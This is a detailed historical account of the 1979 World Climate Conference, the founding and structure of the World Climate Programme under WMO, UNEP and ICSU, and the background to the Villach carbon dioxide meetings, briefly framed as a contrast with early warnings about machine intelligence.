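# The 1979 World Climate Conference and World Climate Programme: the organisation behind the Villach climate meetings, and what warnings about machine intelligence lacked

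## The three organisations and the climate question before 1979

The World Climate Programme is an international programme on climate data, the practical uses of climate knowledge, the effects of climate on society, and climate research. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, set it up in 1979, a few months after holding the first World Climate Conference in Geneva. WMO shared the work with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU).

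In October 1985 the same three organisations called a week-long meeting of climate scientists at Villach, in Austria. The participants came as individual experts, and nothing they agreed could bind a government. Yet within about three years governments had set up their own permanent body for assessing climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). One of the UN *General Assembly resolutions on Protection of global climate* recalls the Villach conclusions and credits the three organisations with much of the early work. Part of the usual explanation for the IPCC's quick creation is that an organisation had already existed for six years when the experts met, so they did not have to build one first. People who warned early about machine intelligence had no comparable organisation behind them.

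### Who belongs to what

WMO had 188 member states and territories in 2009 (Zillman, 2009, *A History of Climate Activities*). National weather services represent most of them. WMO's predecessor, the International Meteorological Organization of 1873, was non-governmental, and the change to a body of states in the early 1950s gave WMO's decisions official standing. All members meet every four years in the World Meteorological Congress, which sets policy and the budget. A smaller Executive Committee (later renamed the Executive Council) meets every year, and a Secretary-General runs the office in Geneva.

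Governments themselves have therefore agreed to any resolution that Congress passes. WMO can set common standards for observations and organise joint systems such as the World Weather Watch, the network through which countries collect and exchange weather data. But the countries own the stations and pay for them, and the delegates come from weather services, which have no say over energy or taxation at home.

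UNEP is the youngest of the three. The UN General Assembly created it in 1972, after a conference on the environment in Stockholm, and in those years elected the 58 states that sat on its Governing Council. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, led it through most of the events covered here. UNEP had a fund of voluntary contributions but no observing network or research laboratories. It could propose and fund work and convene meetings, but it depended on others to carry out the work. Its representative told the UN Economic and Social Council in July 1974 that UNEP hoped, in its co-ordinating role, to help other agencies agree on who should do what.

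ICSU, now part of the International Science Council, was a federation of national academies and scientific unions, with one union for each discipline or group of disciplines. The unions had their own subdivisions. The International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics, for example, contained seven associations, including one for meteorology, and the associations ran specialised commissions. When a subject crossed disciplines, ICSU could set up a special committee, as it did for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a campaign of joint observations by 67 nations. ICSU could find the right scientists and bring them together across the Cold War divide, but it could not commit a state to anything.

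In 1973 the organisers of a joint WMO–ICSU research programme asked China to take part in one of its experiments, on how air masses change as they pass over the sea. The Chinese declined, saying they could not join a venture of the two bodies while they were outside ICSU.

### Carbon dioxide and the yardstick of doubling

Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which gives off that energy as infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and some other gases let most sunlight through but absorb part of the infrared and radiate some of it back down. This greenhouse effect keeps the surface warmer than it would otherwise be, and burning coal, oil and gas strengthens it by adding carbon dioxide to the air. The basic physics dates from the nineteenth century, but the measurements came much later. Charles David Keeling began regular carbon dioxide readings on Mauna Loa in Hawaii with money from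 the International Geophysical Year, and by 1961 he could show a steady rise. In 1965 a panel of American scientists warned, in an appendix that Peterson (2008) calls prescient, that fossil fuels could rapidly reshape the climate.

Climate scientists compare estimates by asking how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Doubling is a convenient unit because each further tonne of the gas has a little less effect than the one before, so that every doubling adds roughly the same warming. In symbols,

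ΔT ≈ S × log₂(C / C₀)

where ΔT is the eventual warming, C₀ and C are the concentrations before and after, and S is the warming from one doubling. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney put S at about 3 °C, with a probable range from 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

The formula also shows why scientists in the 1970s could expect warming they could not yet see. WMO (1976) put the increase in carbon dioxide since the late nineteenth century at 10 per cent or more. With S at 3 °C, a 10 per cent increase gives about 0.4 °C of warming, and only after the oceans have had time to warm. The world had already warmed by about 1 °C since the cold centuries before 1850, unevenly and for reasons nobody could establish. The northern hemisphere had also been cooling again for some years.

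### A template: the Global Atmospheric Research Programme

WMO and ICSU already had a working model for a joint programme in the Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP), which they set up in October 1967. GARP ran until 1982 and was the largest international undertaking in the atmospheric sciences up to that time.

The research programme took six years to negotiate, and much of the argument was over which organisation should control it. President Kennedy proposed co-operation in weather prediction to the UN General Assembly in September 1961, and the Assembly turned first to WMO. That worried Thomas Malone, an American meteorologist who had helped to put the idea before Kennedy's advisers. Malone wanted academic scientists to have a strong position, and WMO was an organisation of weather services. Heymann (2025) recounts in *Science diplomacy and politics* that Malone used contacts in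 Washington to obtain a further resolution in December 1962, which invited ICSU to develop a research programme alongside WMO's. In the International Science Council's simpler account, the invitation followed the success of the Geophysical Year. Heymann's account is more detailed, but it relies partly on Malone's own recollections, and Heymann warns that no archive is available to check them against.

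ICSU then spent two years deciding which of its many bodies should do the planning, while the head of the British weather service wanted to leave ICSU out. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who had to steer the matter through and later became the first chairman of the IPCC, complained to a friend in 1964 that the formal difficulties were "just unbelievable". Bolin pressed for a small working group instead of a large committee with a seat for every interested union, and by the end of that year he largely had one.

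The final arrangement consisted of a signed agreement between WMO and ICSU and a Joint Organizing Committee of 12 scientists, chaired by Bolin. One member, Yoshimitsu Ogura of the University of Tokyo, wrote a report in Japanese on the first meeting, *GARP組織委員会第一回会合報告* (Ogura, 1968). It lists members from ten countries, including two each from the United States and the Soviet Union. The committee met at WMO's headquarters in April 1968 and first confirmed that each member sat as an individual and represented no organisation or country.

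The committee could not order anyone to do anything. Its recommendations went to both parent bodies, and only what both approved went ahead. For field experiments it worked out a sequence of stages, which WMO's Executive Committee accepted:

- The scientists on the committee define the problem and the measurements that it requires.
- The committee's staff and WMO's secretariat draw up an observing plan, which goes to WMO and ICSU for approval.
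- A group whose members have ties to government agencies turns the plan into a schedule of ships, aircraft and stations.
- The participating countries carry it out, with the committee as adviser.
- Universities and weather services analyse the results, and the committee reports on them.

Scientists thus chose the questions, and states took part where the work needed their equipment and money. Neither parent body could have carried out all five stages alone.

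Between meetings, a small Joint Planning Staff in Geneva kept the work going. The shared fund that paid its costs was modest, but the fund and the staff posts continued after each meeting closed. ICSU and WMO's *Report of the Ninth Session of the Joint Organizing Committee for GARP* (1974) describes how countries lent scientists to the staff. A Soviet researcher had just left after more than four years, and a professor from Wisconsin was due to come for six months. When the estimated cost of the staff for 1974 came out about $44,000 over budget, WMO and ICSU agreed to split the excess equally if they had to.

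GARP was mostly about weather. The committee defined its final aim as a sound physical basis for long-range forecasting, and its main purpose was to find out what observations and computer models would allow reliable forecasts a week or more ahead. A second objective, concerning climate, was to understand what determines the average behaviour of the atmosphere. The two aims overlapped a good deal, since a model of the whole atmosphere's circulation can serve either, and by 1974 one of the five groups co-ordinating GARP's modelling dealt only with climate. That summer Bolin chaired a GARP conference in Stockholm on the physics and modelling of climate, for which UNEP provided $70,000. All three later partners therefore had a part in a climate meeting five years before the World Climate Programme existed.

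The resemblance between GARP and what followed was deliberate. Robert White, the American administrator who chaired the 1979 conference, wrote in 1982 that GARP's science and politics should guide the World Climate Programme. He singled out the joint committee as an institutional innovation and praised the freedom its parent organisations had given it.

### From the Sahel drought to an expert panel

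Food shortages did more to put climate before governments than a research programme for weather forecasters could have done alone. From 1968 the rains failed repeatedly in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and estimates of the deaths range from 18,000 to 500,000. The Soviet grain harvest fell from 181 million tonnes in 1971 to 168 million in 1972, and Moscow bought American wheat equal to nearly a third of a normal US crop. World cereal production fell by 2.2 per cent in 1972, the first substantial drop in over a decade. The northern hemisphere also had a run of very cold winters.

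Naylor (2023), in *The Bryson synthesis*, argues that these events did not make the case for climate research on their own. Aid officials treated the Sahel drought as a passing misfortune, and the Soviet purchases made headlines as a political scandal. Reid Bryson, a climatologist at the University of Wisconsin, presented them to a US Senate subcommittee in October 1973 as a single story of climatic change. Food prices were rising fast at the time, and senators wanted an explanation. Many of Bryson's colleagues thought his forecast went far beyond the evidence. Naylor shows that official interest in climate grew at about the same time, but leaves open how much of the growth was due to Bryson.

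Part of Bryson's message was that the northern hemisphere had been cooling since 1940 and would probably keep cooling for decades. Journalists went further, and Time's *Another Ice Age?* (1974) is typical of the coverage. There was no scientific consensus that an ice age was coming, and Peterson treats the belief in such a consensus as a later myth. But it was hard for a government in 1974 to tell what scientists did think, and no official body was responsible for advising it.

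On 15 April 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, told a special session of the UN General Assembly that the implications for food and population policy would be "ominous" if the world's climate was changing. (Naylor places the speech at the World Food Conference, but the US State Department's *Editorial Note* places it at the special session.) Although the delegates had met to discuss raw materials and development, according to Zillman the session also called on WMO to study climate change. The request gave WMO a mandate from the General Assembly on a subject that its own members had until then left largely to researchers. In 1975 the World Meteorological Congress decided that WMO should take the lead in promoting studies of climatic change and issue authoritative statements on it.

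A panel of eight experts under W. J. Gibbs of Australia wrote the first of these for WMO's Executive Committee. Two of GARP's founders, Malone and Bolin, sat on the panel. Its report is dated June 1976, but histories usually give the year as 1977, and Zillman cites it from that year's WMO *Bulletin*.

The panel was calm about cooling. It said the present warm period would presumably give way to another ice age some day, but too slowly for anyone to notice within the next 100 or 200 years. The chance of a very rapid cooling in that time was very small, though not zero. The panel added that even this estimate would not hold if carbon dioxide warmed the planet, as seemed likely. If people burned most of the fossil fuel reserves over the next century or two, the carbon dioxide concentration would rise to several times its present level, temperatures would rise by several degrees, and the warmth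 would last for centuries after the fuel had run out. Zillman fairly summarises the panel as having largely dismissed the talk of cooling and reaffirmed the expectation of warming.

However, the panel had found no clear evidence that human activity was yet causing unusual weather anywhere, beyond local effects such as the warmth of cities, and its report was not an alarm about carbon dioxide. In the statement it adopted based on the report, the Executive Committee ranked man-made change as at least as great a concern as natural change, but conceded that nobody could yet say how large it would be. Most of the practical advice concerned ordinary droughts, floods and cold spells. Governments were advised to make better use of the climate records they already had, for instance by working out the odds of rain in a district before paying for an irrigation or farming project there. The panel wanted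 results expressed as crop yields and production costs, so that economists and politicians could use them directly.

This mixture made political sense for an organisation of weather services. A government with no interest in the greenhouse effect could still want better advice on drought, and the same data and models would be useful for both. Zillman, WMO's president from 1995 to 2003, credits the report with inspiring WMO's first plans for a World Climate Programme shared among several agencies and prompting the decision to hold a World Climate Conference in 1979.

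## The World Climate Conference of February 1979

### Organisers and participants

WMO's Executive Committee decided in mid-1977 to call a scientific and technical conference on climate, which met in Geneva from 12 to 23 February 1979. Robert White, then at the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired the organising committee. Some of its members were delegates from international bodies, and others were scientists who represented only themselves. In *The World Climate Conference*, an advance notice of the event, White (1978) stressed that all the experts would attend in a personal capacity. He also insisted that this would not be a specialised meteorological conference. Its subtitle was "A Conference of Experts on Climate and Mankind".

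The Food and Agriculture Organization helped to organise the sessions on farming, forestry and fisheries, UNESCO those on ecology and marine resources, and the World Health Organization those on health. UNEP supported many sessions across the programme. Mostafa Tolba of UNEP and Sir John Kendrew, the Secretary-General of ICSU, both spoke at the opening. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, had brought the main speakers together in April 1978 to review their papers.

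The first week was an open symposium with some two dozen commissioned papers. About 350 specialists attended, from 53 countries and 24 international organisations by Zillman's count. Katayama (1979), a Japanese participant, wrote in *世界気候会議と世界気候計画* that only about a third were climatologists or meteorologists. The others worked in fields such as energy, food, water, health and economics. Chinese scientists, who had stayed out of a GARP experiment in 1973, contributed a paper on their country's climate, and a speaker from an oil industry forum discussed offshore drilling.

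Only invited experts stayed for the second week, to draft the conclusions. Histories usually give their number as 100, but the four working groups that Katayama lists had 119 members in total. White had planned for about 100 experts in addition to the main speakers, which probably explains the difference. One group dealt with climate data and their uses (33 members), another with human influence on climate (28), a third with the effects of climate on society (34) and the last with research (24). The timetable in WMO's *Proceedings of the World Climate Conference* (1979) allowed each group only three half-day sessions before report-writing began.

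### The text of the Declaration

The experts adopted the Declaration of the World Climate Conference unanimously. In the opening appeal they found it "now urgently necessary" for the nations of the world:

- to take full advantage of what people already knew about climate;
- to improve that knowledge significantly;
- to foresee and to prevent man-made changes in climate that might harm humanity.

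The experts then turned to droughts, floods, failed harvests and declining fisheries, and pointed out that developing countries were especially vulnerable. They discussed carbon dioxide later, and were more certain of its increase than of its effects. They had "some confidence" that burning fossil fuels, clearing forests and changing land use had raised the amount in the air by about 15 per cent in a century. It was still rising by about 0.4 per cent a year. But they wrote that it "appears plausible" that the extra gas can contribute to a gradual warming of the lower atmosphere, especially at high latitudes. The details of any change in rainfall or temperature patterns were "still poorly understood".

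The experts said that some effects might be detectable before the end of the twentieth century and significant before the middle of the twenty-first. They added that redirecting much of the world economy, including energy production, would take about as long, if it proved necessary. This is the nearest they came to an argument for acting early. Although they did not draw the conclusion themselves, a country that waited for significant effects before changing its energy supply would be decades late.

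They were much firmer about deliberate attempts to alter the climate on a large scale. They called it "irresponsible" to consider such projects before scientists could predict the consequences, and said governments would first have to reach an international agreement.

The Declaration also made co-operation on climate conditional on peace, a point that had caused trouble in the first week. E. K. Fedorov, a senior Soviet climatologist, spoke directly after White's opening address and ended by saying that concerted action on climate required countries to secure a lasting peace, and to stop the arms race and disarm so that they could afford the work. According to Katayama, experts from the Soviet bloc spent the first two days making long speeches in support of Fedorov while pretending to ask questions, which badly disrupted the programme. On the third morning White restricted discussion to scientific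 matters. Katayama thought Fedorov's proposal was entirely right but could not see why anyone should raise it there.

White's ruling ended the speeches, but the text still mentioned peace. The experts wrote that international co-operation could succeed only "under conditions of peace", and returned to the point in their closing sentence. They also warned that nuclear war might change the climate on a large scale, but did not mention disarmament. This looks like a compromise, since nobody could object to peace, while an appeal for disarmament would have taken sides in an argument between governments that the experts did not represent.

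Their main recommendation, as WMO published it, was that WMO's proposed World Climate Programme "deserves the strongest support of all nations".

### Prevention as an aim

The third appeal reads like a call for action against global warming, but historians say the conference called for no policy action. In *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, Franz (1997) dates the issue's move from science into international politics to 1985–88.

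The text supports the historians if "policy action" means measures to limit warming. The experts named prevention as an aim but attached no measures to it. They set no limit on emissions, proposed no treaty on carbon dioxide, and did not ask any country to burn less coal or oil. Their summary of the World Climate Programme's purposes included the means to foresee changes in climate and help for nations in using climate data, but not prevention. Near the end they did ask nations to work together to protect soils and forests and to reduce pollution of the air and oceans. This was a request for action of a kind, but it was very general, and they did not connect it with any particular gas. The word "urgently" applies equally to all three appeals, including the one to make better use of existing knowledge. A government could have answered the whole appeal in 1979 by funding research and improving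 its climate services.

The working group on human influence came a little closer to proposing a policy. Its report also covered other greenhouse gases, including the chlorofluoromethanes then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The group wrote that reducing these would in many cases do less economic harm than reducing carbon dioxide, "should it be desirable" to do so. Katayama summarises this as a recommendation to cut emissions soon wherever the economic damage would not be serious. The printed English is only conditional, so Katayama's version is probably too strong. The Declaration lists these gases only among the subjects that required careful study.

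The third appeal later became more prominent. The Second World Climate Conference quoted it in its 1990 statement, which also reported a "clear scientific consensus", absent in 1979, on the range of warming to expect in the twenty-first century.

### Disagreements behind the cautious wording

Nobody at Geneva seriously disputed that carbon dioxide was increasing, but how fast it would continue to increase was less certain. In a paper on human influences, R. E. Munn and L. Machta described model calculations in which the gas reached twice its pre-industrial level in the early to mid twenty-first century. Those calculations assumed that the world would burn more fuel each year until reserves became hard to extract. Apart from wars and recessions, fuel use had been growing by an average of 4 to 5 per cent a year. If the concentration had instead kept rising by 0.4 per cent a year, the doubling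 would have been about 140 years away. The date therefore depended heavily on energy use, which climatologists had no special ability to forecast.

Deforestation added a further uncertainty. Bert Bolin estimated that it released between 1 and 5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with about 4.5 billion from fossil fuels. Only about 2.2 billion tonnes a year stayed in the air. Scientists had previously left deforestation out of their calculations and assumed that plants and the oceans absorbed the rest. As Katayama explains, the figures no longer balanced, and without a reliable account of where the carbon went, scientists could not easily predict how much of any future emissions would stay in the atmosphere.

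Estimates of the warming itself also varied widely. Katayama lists eight calculations for about twice the then-current concentration, ranging from 0.7 to 2.9 °C. The highest figure came from the most elaborate model, a three-dimensional simulation by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald. Sceptics in the audience objected that the models did not properly treat clouds and ocean currents, which might weaken or strengthen the effect. The WMO volume's summary of the debate records an apparent consensus that the models were nonetheless roughly right, perhaps within a factor of about two. The Charney panel did not report until later in 1979.

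The formula for doubling implied that the 15 per cent increase so far would eventually warm the Earth by 0.1 °C using the lowest of the eight results and by 0.6 °C using the highest. The working group on human influence accepted that the warming was not yet measurable. Fedorov, who put the recent cooling of the northern hemisphere at about 0.5 °C, thought it was ending and a warming trend was just beginning. Others doubted that the temperature records showed any clear worldwide trend. In the Declaration, the experts said the cooling was similar to earlier natural episodes and nobody knew whether it would continue.

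Even participants who expected warming disagreed about whether it would do harm. The models could not provide the regional predictions that national planners needed. White told the conference that there would be winners and losers. Some participants expected more carbon dioxide to improve harvests, at least where nothing else limited crop growth, and others proposed that countries that gained should help those that lost. Several of the main papers, one of them an economic study, concluded that there was no immediate need to regulate human activities for the sake of the climate.

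The working groups' reports still show these differences. The group on human influence wrote that carbon dioxide deserved the "most urgent attention" of the world's nations, while the group on social effects found "little agreement" among scientists about the size or timing of future change. The first group was asking for faster research, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to. That group also argued that any curb on fossil fuels would have to be worldwide to be effective. Fedorov had already asked whom scientists were addressing with their proposals for cutting fuel use, and who was supposed to carry them out. The conference had no answer, and most participants thought it too early for a conference of ministers.

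Robert Kates, an American geographer who wrote a replacement paper at short notice, challenged the assumption that decisions could wait for the science. He argued that people would always have to make the important choices under uncertainty and with conflicting goals, so it was better to discuss the values involved openly. He asked whether people could burn fossil fuel "with moral impunity" if doing so would create a climate unknown for two million years. He also wanted governments to act on existing knowledge of floods, droughts and tropical cyclones, and estimated that this could cut the death toll by 85 per cent. But he did not propose a limit on fossil fuels either.

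### What WMO had planned beforehand

The World Climate Programme that the experts warmly recommended was already being planned before they met. By Katayama's account, WMO's Executive Committee had agreed on the need for the programme at the 1977 session where it decided to hold the conference. The UN Economic and Social Council had since endorsed the idea, and WMO's Secretary-General had drawn up a proposed plan for 1980–83 for the next World Meteorological Congress, which would open about two months after the conference closed. White described the programme in the opening address, and the organisers based the second week largely on its planned structure. The Executive Committee had also asked the conference to review and approve a draft plan for studying the effects of climate on society.

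The programme Congress set up followed the conference's recommendations fairly closely, as Zillman observes, but this is weak evidence of the conference's influence because the experts had been working from WMO's outline. Their endorsement was still useful to WMO. White warned the participants that governments faced many urgent requests for money and would not accept "mere assertions" that climate could do serious economic damage. Support from agricultural scientists, water engineers and economists carried more weight than a request from the weather services alone.

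The experts did contribute to the detail. Katayama, who sat in the research group, reports that the working groups' papers went straight into the outline plan attached to Congress's resolution. The papers were uneven in quality. The research group could draw on several years of discussion within GARP and listed nine priorities, with the role of the oceans third. The group on social effects had no comparable preparation and mostly set out principles, though it advised WMO to begin with fewer than a dozen projects.

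Human influence on climate had no separate part in WMO's four-part outline. The experts gave it its own working group and report because they thought it affected all four parts. It did not become a fifth part of the programme, but Katayama says the conference decided to set up a special committee on the subject.

In the opening address, White had also said that "some mechanism" was needed to produce global assessments of environmental effects that all nations would accept, since one country's projects might affect another's climate. The experts left this proposal out of the Declaration.

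## The World Climate Programme as a standing organisation

The Eighth World Meteorological Congress met in Geneva in April and May 1979 and set up the World Climate Programme in its Resolution 29, with work to begin in 1980. The resolution had an outline plan attached, covering the years to 1983. Katayama calls this plan the first, so WMO's members evidently expected others to follow.

### Mandate, staff and money

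Standing machinery means an organisation with a continuing mandate, staff and money, which outlasts any one meeting or report. Its mandate lets the staff take up new questions in their field without asking permission each time. They know whom to invite to a meeting and remember what the last one left unresolved. A regular income lets them plan several years ahead.

A conference has these things only while it lasts. Once the specialists had left Geneva in February 1979, none of them had the job of carrying out the Declaration, which they had to leave to WMO's Congress. A one-off assessment ends when its report appears, so anyone who wanted to update the Charney panel's estimate five years later would have had to appoint another panel.

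A research grant pays particular scientists to study a particular question for a fixed time. It does not entitle them to call an international meeting or report to governments, even if their work is excellent.

The World Climate Programme rested only on a resolution of WMO's members and on arrangements between organisations. No parliament had to ratify it, so WMO could start work within a year of the conference. For the same reason, nobody could use the programme to make a country do anything about its emissions. A treaty body has more authority, because states create it through an agreement that binds those who join. One example is the Conference of the Parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which 155 countries signed in 1992.

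### The four components

Congress divided the programme into four components. WMO's official summary, *World Climate Programme (WCP)*, explains that these were led by the organisations whose existing work came closest to each subject.

| Component | Lead | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Climate data | WMO | Recover old records, improve observing networks and make data easier to exchange |
| Climate applications | WMO | Help planners use climate information in farming, water supply, energy and health |
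| Climate impact studies | UNEP, at WMO's invitation | Find out how climate affects societies and which are most vulnerable |
| Climate research | WMO and ICSU jointly | Find out how far climate is predictable and how much people influence it |

The data component's planners wanted countries to search for instrument records going back 100 years or more, check their quality and put them into a form that others could use. They gave the highest priority to extending the existing networks, particularly satellites and ocean observations, and to data systems that would work across borders. They gave lower priority to information on ecology, society and the economy because much of it lay outside WMO's field. Congress gave the data component to the Commission for Special Applications of Meteorology and Climatology, one of WMO's technical commissions.

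The applications component was for countries that could already benefit from existing climate knowledge. Many regions had enough information to plan a reservoir or choose a crop more sensibly, but planners undervalued and seldom used it. The remedies were training, better delivery of information, and new methods for the users in the table. Developing countries needed more help because they generally lacked both the data and the specialists.

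The impact component had the widest subject and the least developed plan. Katayama lists four tasks:

- to identify the direct effects of climate on human activities;
- to study how climate and those activities affect each other;
- to develop methods, such as case studies and numerical models, for relating climate to environmental and economic conditions;
- to find out what makes some societies especially vulnerable and others adaptable.

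WMO, as a meteorological organisation, had little expertise in any of this. UNEP offered full co-operation and as much of the money as it could provide. By the end of 1979 UNEP officials were working out the details with WMO, and both organisations expected to need help from the UN agencies for food, health and education.

The research component, originally called the Climate Change and Variability Research Programme, took over most of the work on carbon dioxide. The fourth priority of the conference's research group was to study how carbon dioxide, ozone and other gases that affect the Earth's heat balance move through the air, the oceans and living things. The group confined itself to changes lasting from a few weeks to a few decades, over areas at least 1,000 kilometres across. It stopped at a few decades partly because planners seldom looked further ahead and partly because data and models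 were not good enough for longer periods.

WMO's Secretary-General, D. A. Davies, presented the programme's four components to the UN Economic and Social Council on 5 July 1979. The Council wanted prompt help for national planners. According to the summary record (United Nations, 1979), Davies said that the applications and impact components served that aim directly, while research and data did so "somewhat less directly". The work most likely to show whether carbon dioxide was dangerous was therefore harder to justify to the Council than advice on crops and water, but governments could support both through a single programme.

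In 2011 WMO's Congress closed the programme's impact component at UNEP's request and merged the data and applications work into a new programme of climate services. The research programme still exists. WMO's *World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)* describes hundreds of scientists working on the programme's projects and lists three sponsors: WMO, the International Science Council (ICSU's successor) and the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission of UNESCO.

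### One programme, different sponsors

WMO, UNEP and ICSU all sponsored the World Climate Programme, but only WMO and ICSU sponsored the World Climate Research Programme within it. UNEP led the impact studies and had no formal share in directing the research. Because the names are similar, a common mistake in short accounts is that all three organisations ran a single climate research programme together.

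Congress had wanted an even wider partnership. In Resolution 29 it invited UNEP, UNESCO, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the International Fund for Agricultural Development to collaborate, along with two non-governmental bodies, ICSU and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. Zillman writes that Congress sought co-sponsors for the whole programme among these organisations because the subject already reached well beyond meteorology.

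The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission became a sponsor of the research only in 1993, although it had been taking part for at least ten years. Oceans store heat and absorb carbon dioxide, so climate researchers needed oceanographers, few of whom worked for weather services. UNESCO and ICSU had therefore set up a joint Committee on Climatic Changes and the Ocean. The commission's *Principles Governing Co-operation Between Unesco and the International Council of Scientific Unions* (1983) made this committee responsible for planning ocean experiments and gave it considerable freedom in how to do so. The commission itself, whose members were states, took charge where an experiment needed ships, money or other help from governments. This was much the same division of labour as in GARP.

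A World Climate Programme office maintained contact between the four components. WMO had the lead in guiding and co-ordinating the programme, but neither UNEP nor ICSU answered to WMO, so co-ordination depended on their agreement. For the two components that WMO ran, Congress asked the Executive Committee to consider setting up a scientific and technical advisory committee, which would also encourage other agencies to take part. An advisory committee for the data and applications work existed by 1991, when Congress widened its membership.

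### The Joint Scientific Committee

The agreement between WMO and ICSU on climate research came into force on 1 January 1980 and followed their 1967 agreement on GARP. Bolin (2010), in *Global research initiatives in meteorology and climatology*, treats the new programme as the outcome of two decades of effort. GARP had been preparing a large climate project for the 1980s, to follow the global weather experiment then in progress. That experiment used about five geostationary satellites, 50 research ships and 300 drifting or moored buoys, and Davies expected its data to be very valuable to climate researchers. Under the new arrangement, GARP's Joint Organizing Committee would close within two or three years and hand its unfinished work to a new Joint Scientific Committee.

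The new committee had 12 members, six from WMO and six from ICSU. Katayama found a remarkable number of clauses in the agreement requiring the two organisations to work as complete equals, and guessed that GARP had leaned too far towards ICSU. That guess fits Thomas Malone's early efforts to secure academic scientists a strong position in GARP. However, the committee's supporting Joint Planning Staff would all be WMO employees.

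The fullest rules are in a later text, WCRP's *Agreement Between the World Meteorological Organization, the International Council of Scientific Unions* (1993), which replaced the 1980 agreement when the oceanographic commission joined. By then the committee had grown to 18 members, and other details may have changed too. Each sponsor proposes candidates, but all three must agree on the full list and appoint the members jointly. They look for scientific knowledge and "breadth of vision", and for a balance among specialists in the atmosphere, the oceans, water and the polar regions. The agreement does not reserve seats for particular countries. Members serve four years, and the sponsors can extend a term by two years at a time.

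If the sponsors cannot agree on new members, the existing committee carries on for another year and they try again, so the programme is not left without a committee. Any sponsor can end the agreement, but only with two years' notice, which gives the others time to rearrange the work.

The committee decides on the programme's scope, scientific strategy, objectives and priorities. It meets at least once a year, elects a chairman and can set up working groups within its approved budget. Each sponsor may send one or two observers to a session and receives a report afterwards. The chairman also prepares an annual report on the whole programme.

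These powers are considerable on paper, but they do not extend to the research itself. National institutes do nearly all of it, with their own staff and mostly with money from their own governments. The committee can recommend priorities to those institutes and their funding agencies, and it can propose experiments too large for one country, but it cannot compel anyone to follow its advice. Its influence depends on whether scientists and funding agencies respect its judgement, so the choice of members matters a good deal.

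A director heads the Joint Planning Staff, whose office is at WMO in Geneva. The three sponsors choose the director by consensus after hearing from the committee's officers, and WMO's Secretary-General makes the appointment. The director answers to the committee's chairman on scientific matters and to the Secretary-General on money and administration. The staff prepare plans and reports, organise the working groups, and follow each part of the programme between the committee's sessions. Some are WMO employees and others are on loan from the other sponsors.

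The programme's two main objectives show how far such an arrangement can preserve a purpose. In 1979 the research group at the World Climate Conference wanted to determine how far climate is predictable and how far human activities influence it. The sponsors kept both objectives in the agreement of 1993, along with the time range of weeks to decades and the minimum distance of 1,000 kilometres, but added that assessments of greenhouse warming needed a longer view. By then the committee's membership had grown by half, the programme had gained a sponsor, and research had moved on to three large international projects on the tropical oceans, the world ocean's circulation, and the movement of energy and water through the atmosphere.

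### What Congress postponed

Congress also considered calling a conference of ministers and setting up a body of governments and international agencies to oversee the whole programme, but did neither. Most experts at the February conference had thought a ministerial meeting premature because too little was known about climate. Ministers would also have had no specific proposal to accept or reject.

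Zillman reports that Congress also judged the co-ordinating body premature. Katayama, writing in December 1979, says that the delegates discussed it in detail, recognised that such a body was needed and asked WMO's Executive Committee to take the matter up. As Katayama understood the plan, the body would have represented the participating countries and international organisations, both governmental and non-governmental. The two accounts are compatible if Congress accepted the need in principle but thought it too early to act. In either case, the programme began with a liaison office and no governing body of its own.

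WMO's members set up a broad co-ordinating committee for the World Climate Programme only at their 1991 Congress. Governments met to discuss the programme as a whole in April 1993, with 360 delegates from 134 countries. By then they had created the IPCC and signed the climate convention.

In the early 1980s, the delay left scientists without any international body where energy or finance ministries had to discuss climate. Governments dealt with the programme through its sponsors' councils and congresses. At WMO, the delegates from weather services could approve a research plan or an expert meeting but not a change in energy policy.

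### National programmes and the Economic and Social Council

Congress urged every country to set up its own climate programme under the international one. Davies told the Economic and Social Council that countries would need to make a great effort to organise observations, field studies and research.

The United States had moved first, with Congress passing a law on a national climate programme in September 1978, months before the Geneva conference. Its first five-year plan was already under way. Japan's Meteorological Agency formed an advisory group of academics and officials in November 1979 to consider its response to climate change and to the new programme. Japanese scientists were separately drafting a national research plan to start in 1983. It is less clear how many other countries followed. The intergovernmental meeting of 1993 was still calling for national programmes in all countries,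 so coverage must have been incomplete 14 years after the Geneva conference.

The programme had another audience of governments in the Economic and Social Council, the UN body that reviews the work of the specialised agencies. In 1978 the council had asked WMO to report on its plans. WMO responded with *World Climate Programme* (1979), a 12-page document dated 18 June that contained the conference's Declaration and Resolution 29. Davies introduced it in July, with some emphasis on carbon dioxide and on chemicals that might damage the ozone layer.

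The Council passed the report to its committee on programmes and co-ordination. There it was one of about 15 papers under a single agenda item, with others on tourism, consumer protection and a proposed World Communications Year. The United Nations' *Report of the Economic and Social Council for the year 1979* (1980) records that Argentina's delegate proposed a decision on the programme. After a discussion, the committee recommended that the Council take note of the report and ask WMO for an oral progress report the following summer. The UN Economic and Social Council's decision, *World Climate Programme* (1979), is number 1979/62.

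Taking note of a report is about the least a UN body can do with it. The UN Economic and Social Council promised no money and asked nothing of its members. Its request for a progress report was more useful to WMO, because it put climate back on the agenda a year later, whether or not there had been a drought or a bad harvest in the meantime. On 25 July 1980 the Council adopted another decision on the subject, *World Climate Programme* (decision 1980/180).

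A month later the programme was on the agenda of the UN's Administrative Committee on Co-ordination, which dealt with co-operation among the agencies. WMO's Secretary-General supplied a four-page progress report for the item, *Paper on development of the World Climate Programme since May 1979* (1980).

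## The Villach meetings: what it meant to have a sponsor

In November 1980, the World Climate Programme's first year, WMO, UNEP and ICSU called a joint meeting of experts on carbon dioxide at Villach, Austria. They brought experts there again in September 1983 and October 1985. In histories, "Villach" alone usually means the 1985 meeting, but all three meetings belonged to one series with the same sponsors.

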